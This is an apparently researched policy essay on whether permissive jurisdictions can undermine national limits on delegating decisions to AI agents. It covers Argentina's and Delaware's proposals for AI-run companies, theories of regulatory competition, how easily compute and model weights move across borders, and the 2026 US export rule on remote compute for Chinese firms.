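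Abiri's argument that leads in AI do not last also counts against this position. He reports that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one, in a ranking based on users' votes, shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The faster capable models spread, the less an insurer suffers if its American supplier cuts it off. The insurer cannot replace Dutch permission to sell to Dutch households, but this gives the Netherlands leverage only if the limit covers claims decided abroad.

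Even a frontier developer may not need the clean break with the United States that Redwood Research describes. It can remain American, build data centres in other countries with the US government's approval, and have its agents do the restricted work there. The company would remain under American jurisdiction, but this work would escape the American rule unless the rule covered American companies' operations worldwide.

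The larger difficulty is that the United States may want only to keep its developers, while Redwood Research assumes a home state that might also want to restrain them. The United States did not sign the Paris Call, and if it stayed out of a binding agreement on delegation, its developers would not have to move. Firms from the member states could send restricted work to American companies. The US government, which Redwood Research describes as willing to pressure allies, could also use that pressure against limits that hurt American business. The members would still control access to their own markets, but the United States, as a non-party, would have most of the chip designs, the large cloud providers and the dollar banking system.

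## The argument that permissive jurisdictions do good

Some people think permissive jurisdictions help the firms that use them, the people who deal with those firms, and sometimes even the countries the firms left. People who expect havens to defeat delegation limits and people who expect firms to stay where they are mostly agree that a haven would do harm.

### Argentina's case for limited liability

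In a *Financial Times* article on June 4, 2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, invited the world's AI companies to their country. They promised to keep AI free of "the deadly hand of premature and poorly understood regulation" (Buenos Aires Times, *Milei promises tech firms new laws and ‘unregulated’ AI in Argentina*, 2026). They also offered low corporate taxes and a choice of corporate governance law, though companies would have to disclose their ultimate owners (La Derecha Diario, *Milei proposed to turn Argentina into a global hub for artificial intelligence*).

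Milei and Sturzenegger's main proposal was the "non-human corporation", a company that AI agents or robots would run and that would not need human shareholders. They were arguing against AI regulation in general, but such a company would be AI delegation without limit. *Reformar las reformas* (El Día, 2026) reports that the government has since agreed to require a responsible person or legal entity. The government was still negotiating the bill in late August, according to Beraza's *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar* (2026).

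The economic argument is about limited liability, under which a company's owners can lose what they invested but don't owe the rest of its debts. Suppose 20 people each invest €50,000 in a company whose agents trade machine parts, and the agents run up €3 million in bad orders. With limited liability, the investors lose only their €1 million. In a general partnership, creditors could pursue any of them for the other €2 million, and few people would invest on those terms, however good the agents were.

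Milei and Sturzenegger argue that limited liability, which they trace to the Dutch East India Company of 1602, made the Industrial Revolution possible. They think AI-run companies cannot exist without it, because an agent that uses its own judgement in unpredictable conditions will sometimes do expensive things that nobody foresaw. As a warning, they cite a court case that PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* describes. In 2023 a federal court in California found that it could treat a DAO, an organisation run through blockchain software, as a general partnership, which would leave its members without limited liability.

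Under limited liability, though, the company's creditors bear the €2 million loss. A supplier can protect itself by asking for a deposit, but a cyclist injured by the company's delivery robot never had the chance to negotiate. *Law, Updated, Plus Machine* (aicounsel, 2026) itself notes that early critics thought limited liability would let the wealthy gamble with little to lose.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that nobody can send an AI to prison. In *Se l'intelligenza artificiale guida le aziende* (2026), an Italian version of his reply, he warns that non-human companies would be well equipped to exploit legal loopholes and hard to stop from breaking the law. They could also sue people and donate to political campaigns with no human involved.

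Milei answered in an official statement, Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). He argued that if AI-run firms are riskier, it matters more that their victims can identify assets to claim against, and a legal person has assets of its own. He also saw a tension in Harari's argument. Harari feared that an AI would be reckless because it cannot go to prison, yet expected it to do anything to avoid bankruptcy, its equivalent of death. Milei thinks an AI with that much to lose would be more cautious than a human executive.

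The point about assets is right if the alternative is an anonymous agent with nobody behind it. But in the California case the alternative was a claim against the members, which could be worth more to a victim than a claim against a company with little money. The threat of bankruptcy deters a healthy company much more than a failing one, which has little to lose by gambling. Nobody knows whether the threat of losing its company would influence an AI agent.

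### Delaware's case for visible agents

John Nay, who runs the company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, make a different case for companies managed by AI in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026). They argue that a ban would probably fail because AI agents can already do business on their own, and that if the United States offers them no lawful home, the activity will move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach.

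They would rather give the agents a legal form. A homeowner who buys a worthless roof report from an agent running on an anonymously rented server may never find anyone to sue. If the agent manages a registered company, she has a named company to sue, capital to claim against and a log of what the agent did. Delaware proposes to test this in a supervised trial in which officials could suspend a company. That is far more oversight than Milei's promise of no regulation would allow. Norm Ai, which leads the project's partnership with industry, has a commercial interest in it.

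The argument's main weakness is that only operators who apply become visible. Fraudsters have no reason to apply, and LoPucki was worried about companies engaged in crime. The hypothetical Dutch insurer is already visible, and its policyholders know whom to sue. The gain is limited to operators who would otherwise work anonymously but would accept supervision in return for limited liability. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez don't estimate how many such operators exist.

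Any government can also cite the warning that activity will move offshore. A Dutch minister could use it to argue for dropping the rule that a person must make every decision to refuse a claim, and so could ministers in every other member state. If they all found it persuasive, they would abolish the rule for fear of havens before any firm had left.

Neither the Argentine nor the Delaware argument really answers the concern of Kulveit and colleagues, who fear that people will lose influence once economies no longer need them. A registered, solvent and carefully logged company can operate without human workers just as an anonymous one can. Milei comes closest when he predicts that AI will make it easier to start a business, so that firms become smaller and power more dispersed. But people would still lose influence if those smaller firms didn't need them either.

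### Choosing a government by moving

The classic economic case for competition between governments, Tiebout's *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), is about American suburbs. It addresses a problem with public goods. If a government asks people how much they want a park and taxes them accordingly, they have a reason to understate their interest and enjoy the park at others' expense. Tiebout pointed out that with local services, people reveal what they want by choosing where to live. For example, if lifeguards win higher wages, taxes rise in towns with beaches, and residents who seldom swim have to decide whether the tax savings justify moving inland.

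He was explicit about what his model requires:

- People move freely to the town that suits them best.
- They know what each town offers and charges.
- There are many towns to choose from.
- Jobs tie nobody down, as if everyone lived on dividends.
- No town's services help or harm the residents of another.
- Each set of services has an ideal town size, because something such as the length of the beach is fixed.
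- Towns below that size try to attract residents, and towns above it try to lose them.

Full knowledge may not be necessary. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory*, which draws on a survey of over 500 households, presents evidence that a well-informed minority who shop around can pressure local governments in ways that benefit everyone else.

AI firms may meet Tiebout's mobility requirement better than the suburban families of 1956 did, since software agents have no families to move. But they break his rule against spillovers, which are effects on people outside the community. Tiebout's residents use the local services they pay for, such as a beach, whereas an insurer that moves its claims department to a permissive state leaves its policyholders in Rotterdam. His result supports letting people choose the rules they live under, but not letting a firm choose the rules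 that protect other people.

### Competing for companies

In *Is Regulatory Competition a Problem or Irrelevant for Corporate Governance?*, Romano (2005) applies similar reasoning to American company law. A company can incorporate in any state, and about half of the largest listed companies had chosen Delaware when she wrote. The usual objection is that managers make this choice, so states will compete to please managers at shareholders' expense.

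Romano answers that investors prevent this. If a state's law lets managers enrich themselves, investors pay less for shares of companies formed there, which makes it more expensive for those companies to raise money. Managers therefore have a reason to choose a state whose law investors like. State governments want the fees and legal business, so they watch which companies come and go and amend their laws in response. States may try different solutions to the same problem until one spreads.

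Romano contrasts this with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. The act imposed rules such as fully independent audit committees on all listed companies. Romano reports that most research had found such rules did not improve performance, and argues that a regulator is slower to notice such mistakes when its firms cannot leave.

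This competition depends on the "internal affairs doctrine", under which American courts apply the law of the state where a company is incorporated to relations among its managers and shareholders. Open Casebook, an online law textbook, explains that states could not compete this way if courts instead applied the law of the place where the company has its headquarters, as courts in many other countries do. It also connects Delaware's success with American company law's exclusive focus on shareholders.

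Suppose that letting AI agents refuse claims unsupervised saves the Dutch insurer €3 million a year but costs wrongly refused households €5 million. Investors would bid up the insurer's shares because of the savings. The state that permitted this would gain companies, and its officials would take the higher share price as evidence that the law was good, even though it left people €2 million worse off overall.

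Competition among states works well when the people who choose the law also bear the harm it causes, and badly when that harm falls on people elsewhere. Some AI delegation meets the first condition. If a manufacturer lets agents run its own warehouse and they order too much steel, its owners pay for the mistake. The argument for permissive jurisdictions is strong in that case, but weak when an insurer moves to one and the households it deals with had no say in the move.

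In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose a way to keep the competition while protecting outsiders. A government would set the outcome it wants and license private regulators, and firms would have to buy oversight from one of them. For example, the Dutch state might set a maximum rate of wrongful refusals and let private regulators compete to find the cheapest reliable way to check it. A regulator could work in many countries if it obtained a licence in each. The scheme suits limits on automation that are meant to ensure accurate decisions, but it is less suited to limits meant to keep people in charge, because firms might meet the accuracy target without involving any people.

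### Havens and their high-tax neighbours

Low taxes in one country might even help a neighbour that keeps its taxes high. In *Economic Effects of Regional Tax Havens* (2004), the economists Mihir Desai, Fritz Foley and James Hines found that American multinationals more likely to set up an affiliate in a haven also tended to have faster growth in sales and investment at their affiliates in nearby non-haven countries.

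For example, a factory in a country with a 30% tax rate might earn 10% a year before tax and 7% after it, when the company will build only if it can keep 8%. If the company can book half of the profit in an untaxed haven, it keeps 8.5% and builds. The high-tax country gains the jobs and half the usual tax on a factory that would not otherwise exist. But it also loses half the tax on every factory the company would have built anyway, so its total tax revenue may still fall.

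The mechanism works only if a company can move profits on paper without moving its factory, and if the haven makes investment in neighboring jurisdictions more attractive instead of replacing it. The finding is also an association, and some of the causation may run from growth to haven use, because growing companies have more profit to shelter.

A haven for AI delegation could have a similar effect. An insurer that settles claims cheaply abroad might cut its premiums, sell more policies in the Netherlands and hire more Dutch sales staff. But a government can measure both lost tax revenue and the value of new jobs in money. When an insurer avoids a delegation limit, Dutch households lose the human decisions that the law was meant to secure. The extra investment results from that loss, so it is a clear benefit only if the limit was a mistake.

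### The chance to leave

Governments make mistakes about new technology, and companies' ability to leave limits the damage. The Dutch rule, for example, might lead to a few exhausted employees approving thousands of refusals a day without reading them. If an insurer left, ministers would notice. If wrongful refusals were no more common in the host state, the Dutch would also learn that the approvals achieved nothing. An agreement that covered every country would remove both the option to leave and the comparison, and a badly designed limit could survive for decades.

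Supporters of the Argentine bill share this distrust of regulators. An official defending it in the Senate said the state would stop presuming to know better than private individuals how they should organise their businesses, as Muñoz (2026) reported in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*. In his statement, Milei says he worries less about corporations, which have to compete, than about governments, which alone hold a monopoly of power.

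However, a company's departure doesn't show whether the rule it left was bad. If two rules each cost an insurer €3 million, it has as much reason to leave over one that prevents €5 million of harm to households as over one that prevents none. And comparing countries is informative only if somebody records what happens to the customers. Delaware plans activity logs and a 30-month trial, after which legislators would review the results. Milei and Sturzenegger's plan of no regulation, a new kind of company and low taxes includes no comparable test.

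### Where the three positions part

People who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether the benefits of human control outweigh its drawbacks. But much of the dispute over havens depends on four questions that evidence can help answer.

| Question | Havens will defeat limits | Firms cannot escape | Permissive jurisdictions do good |
|---|---|---|---|
| How mobile are AI operations? | Very mobile, and more so as agents replace staff | Frontier developers are tied to chips, capital and a few states | Mobile enough for good law and low taxes to attract them |
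| What does a legal domicile buy? | Freedom from any requirement of human control | Little, if suppliers and markets remain under other states' control | Limited liability for investors, and a company that victims can sue |
| How much activity do strict rules displace? | Enough to make a limit pointless | Little, if the main supplier states enforce the limit | A good deal, some of it to the benefit of both places |
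| Can other states curb havens once they exist? | Hardly, because new havens replace old ones | Yes, through trade, chips and banking | Perhaps, but doing so could remove a check on bad rules |

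## How easily AI operations can move between countries

An AI operation needs a trained model, data to work on, chips, a building with plenty of electricity, a network connection and a few people. Some AI also does physical work, which has to happen where the goods or the patients are. A model can cross a border in minutes, whereas a large data centre takes years to build, so how easily a firm can move depends on how many of these things it has to move.

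### Model weights, data and network delay

The weights move fastest. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A link of 10 gigabits a second, which is ordinary for a data centre, carries that in about 13 minutes:

8,000 gigabits ÷ 10 gigabits per second = 800 seconds

The Chinese developer Z.AI is planning a model of roughly three trillion parameters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the model's weights would take up about three terabytes. Sending them abroad over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 40 minutes, or an employee could carry them on a pocket-sized drive.

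American export rules no longer control model weights as a separate item, though the president may still be able to restrict their export under emergency powers. The government created an export category for the weights of certain advanced models in January 2025, said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and removed the category in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Fear of theft probably does more than these rules to keep developers from moving weights abroad, since they would have to guard every copy on a foreign server. Firms that use open-weight models don't have this worry, because anyone can download those weights.

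Data moves almost as easily. If the hypothetical Dutch insurer receives a million claims a year, each with 20 megabytes of forms and photographs, the same link can carry a year's files in under five hours. Privacy law may still forbid the transfer.

Distance adds a delay. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal takes 100 milliseconds to travel 10,000 kilometres and back. If an agent that far away consults the insurer's Dutch database 200 times while settling a complicated claim, the delays add up to 20 seconds, which hardly matters if the job takes 20 minutes.

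A robot arm that corrects its grip 100 times a second has 10 milliseconds for each correction, and in that time a signal can travel to a computer at most 1,000 kilometres away and back. The software that controls the arm therefore has to run fairly close by, although the software that decides which parcels the arm should pack can run anywhere.

### Chips, power and buildings

A firm can fly its AI chips to another country, but it needs permission to export them and somewhere to run them. Buying new ones abroad is slow. Orders for the B300, Nvidia's top AI chip, now take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, according to a Taiwanese newspaper report cited in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026).

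AI chips also use a great deal of electricity. Researchers usually measure AI compute in H100-equivalents, which express each chip's performance as a multiple of the H100's, an older Nvidia chip. In January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses (The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026)).

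A large data center campus can take years to build. In 2025 the developer DataVolt signed a $5 billion agreement with Neom, Saudi Arabia's new-city project, for a 1.5-gigawatt campus. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, lists the first 300 megawatts as due to start running in 2028. If each B300 chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, the finished campus could power 750,000 of them. At an assumed $40,000 each, the chips would cost $30 billion, six times the value of the agreement.

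A new haven would also struggle to catch up with the largest data centres, because they are growing so quickly. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024 (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*). If that continues, a country that starts building a record-sized data centre today and finishes in three years will open one with about a thirty-fifth of the capacity of the largest site by then. That would be too little to train the best models, but more than enough to run AI that settles insurance claims.

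### People and physical work

An operation run by AI agents has few employees to move. If an insurer moves its agents out of the Netherlands and its six engineers won't emigrate, they can maintain the agents over the internet. Part of the work then remains in the Netherlands, where inspectors can question the engineers. A frontier developer has far more trouble moving, because its competitors would readily hire any specialists who refused to relocate.

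Most physical work has to be done in a particular place. A surveyor's drone has to fly over the damaged roof in Rotterdam, and a robot that lifts hospital patients has to be in the hospital. Limits on what AI may do in hospitals, in traffic or on building sites should therefore push very little work abroad. The exception is a factory or warehouse that can move and ship its goods back. The greater concern is that limits on office work will push it abroad.

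### Sending the work abroad while the firm stays at home

A firm can move AI work to another country without shipping goods or reassigning staff. An insurer's software, for example, can send the text of a claim over the internet to a model on another company's server, which sends back a decision. The insurer pays for the amount of text the model reads and writes. Cloud companies generally let customers choose the region where their requests run, so switching from Frankfurt to Virginia may require changing only one line of configuration.

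Some providers also move requests between regions to use spare capacity. An insurer that uses such a service may not know which country its AI agents were running in when they refused a claim. Companies could easily, and sometimes unintentionally, avoid a delegation limit that covered only AI hosted in the Netherlands.

AI developers commonly rent compute too. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. A developer can therefore add capacity in another country by signing a contract, if the cloud company has chips there and permission to use them for that customer.

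### From one server to a training run

How much hardware a firm has to find abroad varies enormously with what it does. For a single insurer the answer is very little. Suppose its agents read and write 100,000 tokens per claim (a token is about three-quarters of a word). A million claims a year then comes to 100 billion tokens, or about 3,200 a second on average. One server with eight B300 chips has enough memory for the trillion-parameter model and should manage that load, although a bad winter storm would require more. Stan reports a rental price of $7.19 per chip per hour in late November 2026, so the annual bill is:

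8 chips × $7.19 × 8,760 hours ≈ $504,000

That is about 50 cents a claim. Almost any country with a modern data centre could host the insurer, which could move again within days if that country changed its mind.

Running agents on the scale of a national economy would take far more hardware. Ten million agents, roughly the number of workers in the Netherlands, would need a million B300s to do office work around the clock if each chip could run ten at once. Those chips would cost $63 billion a year to rent at the same price and draw about 2 gigawatts, more than the planned capacity of the whole Neom campus. They are equivalent to roughly 2.5 million H100s, while buyers worldwide have acquired about 20 million H100-equivalents since 2022, by the Epoch AI count that *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) uses. Ten agents per chip is a guess, and better models could make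 it a hundred, which would cut the chips, rent and power needed by a factor of ten. Even then, a small state could not take in that much work without years of construction or a large share of somebody else's capacity.

Training the most capable models is the hardest AI operation to move. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers put enormous numbers of them at one site or a few closely linked sites. Once training ends, though, anyone who has the weights can send them to any country in less than an hour. A government that controls the training site therefore has a lot of power over a model during training, but much less afterwards unless it also controls the weights.

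One haven could therefore plausibly be enough for particular decisions that take little compute, such as refusing claims, but it is unlikely to be enough for most of an economy's office work, at least in the next few years.

### Where the compute is and who owns it

The United States has far more AI compute than any other country by nearly every measure. It hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), though that count includes sites unrelated to AI. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that draws on Epoch AI's estimates, puts the American share of AI computing power at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's below 5%.

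Ownership is similarly concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google has about a quarter of the total, mostly in chips it designed itself (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*).

Studies that map data centres by territory show where chips are but not who runs them. Richardson and colleagues make this criticism of a 2024 map of cloud data centres by Lehdonvirta and others. In Richardson and colleagues' data, American companies operated 27% of the AI projects outside the United States, but those projects accounted for 56% of the investment. Of the investment they could link to an American or Chinese operator, all of it belonged to American operators in 26 countries and to Chinese operators in eight.

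Chip supply is even more concentrated. Stanford HAI reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the leading AI chips, and that Nvidia's designs provide over 60% of the world's AI compute. China's main alternative, Huawei, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026 (Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*).

### Chinese developers in rented data centres

Chinese AI companies have come closest to testing how far AI work can move and whether a government can stop it. They used jurisdictional arbitrage, though to avoid a restriction on chips rather than a limit on delegation.

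The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Since November 2023 it has also required a licence for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries, which the Commerce Department confirmed in May 2026 (Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026)). A Chinese developer would therefore need a licence to buy these chips for its own site in Malaysia.

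A Chinese company that could not legally buy export-controlled chips could still rent them. The Commerce Department concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026)). So a Malaysian or Singaporean company could buy the chips legally and let a Chinese customer use them from Beijing. By November 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance were among the firms training models in Southeast Asia (Semafor, *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025)). Once a model was trained, its owner could run the weights somewhere else (Tom's Hardware, *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs*).

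*ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that compute rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32% in 2027. About two-thirds of the overseas rental demand is in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's total, including what it rents, at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. If both estimates are right, Chinese firms were renting roughly 640,000 H100-equivalents abroad.

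American officials knew for years that Chinese companies were renting computing power. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, suggested in May that they may have chosen not to stop it. Renting gave the government some view of what Chinese companies were doing, kept customers for American cloud firms, and let the government threaten to cut off access later.

On November 19, 2026, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, announced a rule to prevent firms from getting around the chip restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". According to Morrison Foerster, anyone who sends or transfers advanced chips, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American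 arms embargo. The rule also covers those companies' subsidiaries.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that American export rules use for chips. An H100 has a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or about 200 of the newer B300s. An operator can't avoid it by dividing a customer's work among several sites, because the threshold applies to the combined total of data centres that share a workload. The rule also applies after the first sale, so a Malaysian operator that bought the chips to serve a local bank needs a licence to lease them later to a Chinese laboratory.

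Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain licences or "face future export restrictions". A Malaysian operator that already has its chips will still want the next generation, so the United States can influence its contract with a Chinese customer without sending an inspector to either company.

The first effects appeared within a week. Stan reports that data centres in Asia were trying to sell American customers capacity meant for Chinese ones. The rental price of a B300 fell 7% in less than a month, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour, though a year earlier it was only $4.55. Both the prices and the account of spare capacity come from Liquid Compute, a start-up with an interest in the subject because it is building an exchange for compute. Its chief executive declined to name the sellers.

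Moonshot AI, one of China's leading developers, usually leaves six months between major releases. The Business Times reported on November 26 that the company expected this interval to grow to a year or longer if it lost access to overseas compute, according to people familiar with the matter. Z.AI's next flagship model, already late, could slip into 2027.

These reports should be read with some caution. Moonshot's figure is what unnamed sources expect if the company loses all its overseas compute, but the American government may grant some licences. Z.AI's delay was partly due to OpenAI and Anthropic becoming better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. The rule was also barely two weeks old in early December 2026.

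In this episode, a substantial part of a country's AI training moved abroad within about three years, while the companies, their owners and most of their staff stayed at home. This happened because other firms had built the facilities and bought American chips. That dependence gave one government a way to threaten the arrangement. If Moonshot is right, the threat can severely slow a leading developer but can't stop it.

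The rule has a serious gap as a model for enforcing a delegation limit. The insurer's single server is far below the threshold. In the earlier example of an agreement with a 25% leakage rate, 15 million claims moved abroad. At a million claims per server, they would need 15 servers, or 120 B300s, which could all be in one data centre and still fall under the threshold. A government could set a lower threshold, but it would then have to license a huge number of ordinary customers.

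The rule also identifies restricted customers by where they are headquartered. A landlord can find that out far more easily than whether a tenant's AI agents work unsupervised.

### Southeast Asia and the Gulf as hosts

Malaysia is the obvious candidate for a host state. It attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Garcia Herrero estimates that more than 45% of the capacity in Malaysia and in Thailand has links to China.

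The American rule from November requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Stan reports that Malaysia's government told 117 approved data-centre projects to comply. It also advised operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on an American blacklist, including Megaspeed of Singapore (CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026)). Malaysia had made no agreement with the United States to limit what Chinese firms could do with AI, but it depends on American chips.

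Foreign ownership adds to the dependence. Garcia Herrero finds that American private equity firms own four of the ten largest data-centre companies in the region. Two others, Bridge and DayOne, hold 35% of the top ten's capacity and are tied to China mainly through ByteDance. Local banks are the largest known lenders, so a Malaysian government that defied Washington would put those banks' loans at risk.

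Because the rule exempts American buyers, an American cloud company can still fill a Malaysian data centre with chips and sell the use of them to a Dutch insurer. This matters for delegation limits because control over chips makes Southeast Asia a poor refuge from American rules but not from European ones.

The Gulf states have money and energy, but they too need American permission to buy advanced chips. The November rule restored licence requirements for several groups of countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which is listed in Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). Developers could not fill a campus like Neom's with Nvidia chips if the United States objected.

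A host could turn to Chinese chips instead. The Huawei and Cambricon chips that Garcia Herrero compares perform 55 to 75% below the H100, which is itself now an old chip. Chinese developers also want all they can get, so a haven for large-scale automation would struggle to obtain enough. A haven for a few hundred insurers might manage, but it would then depend on Beijing instead of Washington.

### What would settle the question

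Cloud providers don't publish how much of their compute in each country serves customers from other countries, though they could work it out from their billing records. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* finds no sign that they give this figure to the American government either. Without it, estimates are uncertain. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of live capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China based on known owners and tenants, or 63% if every unknown tenant is Chinese.

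Governments could require every large data centre to list its remote users, and publishing the totals by country would show who was renting where. Another American rule already requires something similar of companies that apply to export certain chips to China. They must list remote users from China and seven other places, and the buyer must screen out unauthorised users (BIS). Redwood Research says Nvidia has already built technology that checks a chip's location. This could confirm that the hardware was where its owner claimed, but not who was using it.

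With such records, the November rule would provide a direct test. Researchers could measure how much overseas compute Chinese firms lost in the year after February 2027, and how much they replaced in other countries or at home because of that loss:

replacement rate = compute regained elsewhere ÷ compute lost

If Chinese firms lost the use of 400,000 H100-equivalents and found 100,000 elsewhere, the replacement rate would be 25%. Pessimists about chip controls would find such a low rate hard to explain, because these customers are rich and determined. A rate near 100% would suggest that the controls only lead firms to rent chips elsewhere. Until someone collects the records needed to calculate the rate, researchers can use rougher indicators. Garcia Herrero suggests several, including chip rental prices, Malaysia's server imports, American licence approvals and cancelled leases.

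The test would still be about training and other heavy use. For delegation limits, it would be more useful to record where AI agents handle the tasks of each country's customers, and how that changes when a limit takes effect. A provider knows each customer's billing address and the region that served each request, so it could report the share of Dutch insurers' requests that ran outside the member states in the months before and after the Dutch law took effect. If that share jumped from 20% to 70%, hosting would clearly be mobile, but the figures would not show whether a person had approved the decisions. They would also leave out models that firms run on their own machines, which cannot be detected by counting servers or cloud requests.

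## What a permissive legal domicile gives an AI-run company

Registering a company abroad takes no chips and hardly any electricity, so shortages of these wouldn't limit a haven for legal domicile as they would a haven for hosting. The benefit to an AI-run company would depend on how many of the rules it faces come from the place where it was formed.

### What the law of the place of formation decides

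Suppose three Dutch investors form a company in Argentina with no office and no human manager. Its AI agents sell boiler repairs to Dutch households, quote prices, send out Dutch fitters, collect payment and decide whether to refund dissatisfied customers.

Argentine law would govern the company's internal affairs, such as who may manage it, how the investors vote and share profits, and whether they are liable for its debts. Dutch courts, like American ones, generally apply the law of the place of formation to these matters. But Dutch law governs most of what the company does in the Netherlands.

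| Question | Whose law normally decides |
|---|---|
| Must a human sit on the board? | Argentina |
| Do the investors owe the company's unpaid debts? | Argentina |
| Who may repair a gas boiler in Rotterdam? | Netherlands (licensing) |
| What can a household claim after a bad repair? | Netherlands (consumer law) |
| Are the fitters employees? | Netherlands (labour law) |
| Who collects value-added tax on the repair? | Netherlands (tax law) |
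| Is it a crime to bill for an invented fault? | Netherlands (criminal law) |

The company can't change much of this in its contracts. It could specify that Argentine law applies and that customers must sue in Buenos Aires. But under EU rules, if a trader directs its business to a consumer's country, the consumer keeps the protection of that country's law and can sue there.

So the investors would escape a Dutch law requiring every Dutch company to have a human director, but not one requiring that a person make every decision to refuse a Dutch household a refund.

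The domicile also affects what happens when the company breaks the rules. Suppose a faulty repair causes €2 million of damage and the company has €150,000. The investors lose only their stake, as they would in an ordinary Dutch company. But a Dutch company has a director, whom creditors can sue for serious mismanagement and prosecutors can charge if she ordered an offence. If an AI agent fills that role, there may be nobody in it to sue or charge. Dutch law still applies, but the people behind the company have less to fear from it. The Netherlands could reduce this advantage by requiring foreign companies to carry liability insurance before they sell to households.

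Some states also don't treat a foreign registration as decisive. The Netherlands has special rules for "formally foreign" companies, which do nearly all their business in the Netherlands and have no real tie to the place where they were formed. Courts that instead look to where a company has its headquarters would have trouble locating the headquarters of a company whose agents run in a different data centre every week. They might settle on the investors' home country, which would defeat the purpose of registering abroad.

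### Companies without human members

The idea of a company that no human owns or runs predates the current proposals. Bayern's method of putting a program in control of a company needed no new statute. Someone forms an American limited liability company as its only member, or owner, and signs an operating agreement that binds the company to do whatever a certain program decides. She then puts some money in and withdraws as a member. Many state laws dissolve a company that stays without members, but Bayern thought a well-drafted agreement could avoid this. Two such companies might also own each other. LoPucki doubted that states competing for registrations would close these gaps.

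Quinn notes in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026) that several American states have since passed laws recognising businesses governed through blockchain software. Wyoming's 2021 law lets the founders of a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) choose whether its members or an algorithm will manage it. A typical DAO's software counts votes and carries out fixed instructions. An AI agent that decides which supplier to trust does something closer to a manager's job, which state DAO laws barely address.

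American company law may already allow an AI system to run a company. *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, from a lawyer's newsletter called The Innovation Attorney, cites a 2023 *Science* article arguing that no state's company statutes bar an AI system from making a company's decisions. If that is right, the new proposals mainly add certainty, and a founder willing to accept some legal risk doesn't need to wait for them.

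### Argentina's bill

Argentina's government sent its bill to Congress on May 29, 2026, according to the law firm Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. The bill would replace a 1972 companies law and deals with AI-run companies in two places.

Article 14 of the government's text of the *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026) defines an "automated company" as one that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation. Such a company must declare this in its articles and put the word "Automatizada" in its name. The company is liable with its own assets for damage its agents cause. Another article limits the owners' liability to the contributions they promised, even if the company leaves wages or taxes unpaid.

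A court may, however, disregard the company's separate personality if somebody uses it to break the law, act in bad faith or frustrate other people's rights, and the claimant does not have to prove an intent to defraud. If the three investors put €1,000 into the boiler company and knew that its agents sent out unqualified fitters, a court might make them pay. But the bill requires courts to use this power restrictively, and each ruling applies only to the case in hand.

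Article 14 covers staff, not the board, so a company with shares would still need at least one director, with an address in Argentina for legal notices. It would also need at least one owner. That owner could be another company, and the bill lets single-owner companies own one another, so there might be several companies between the company and its nearest human owner.

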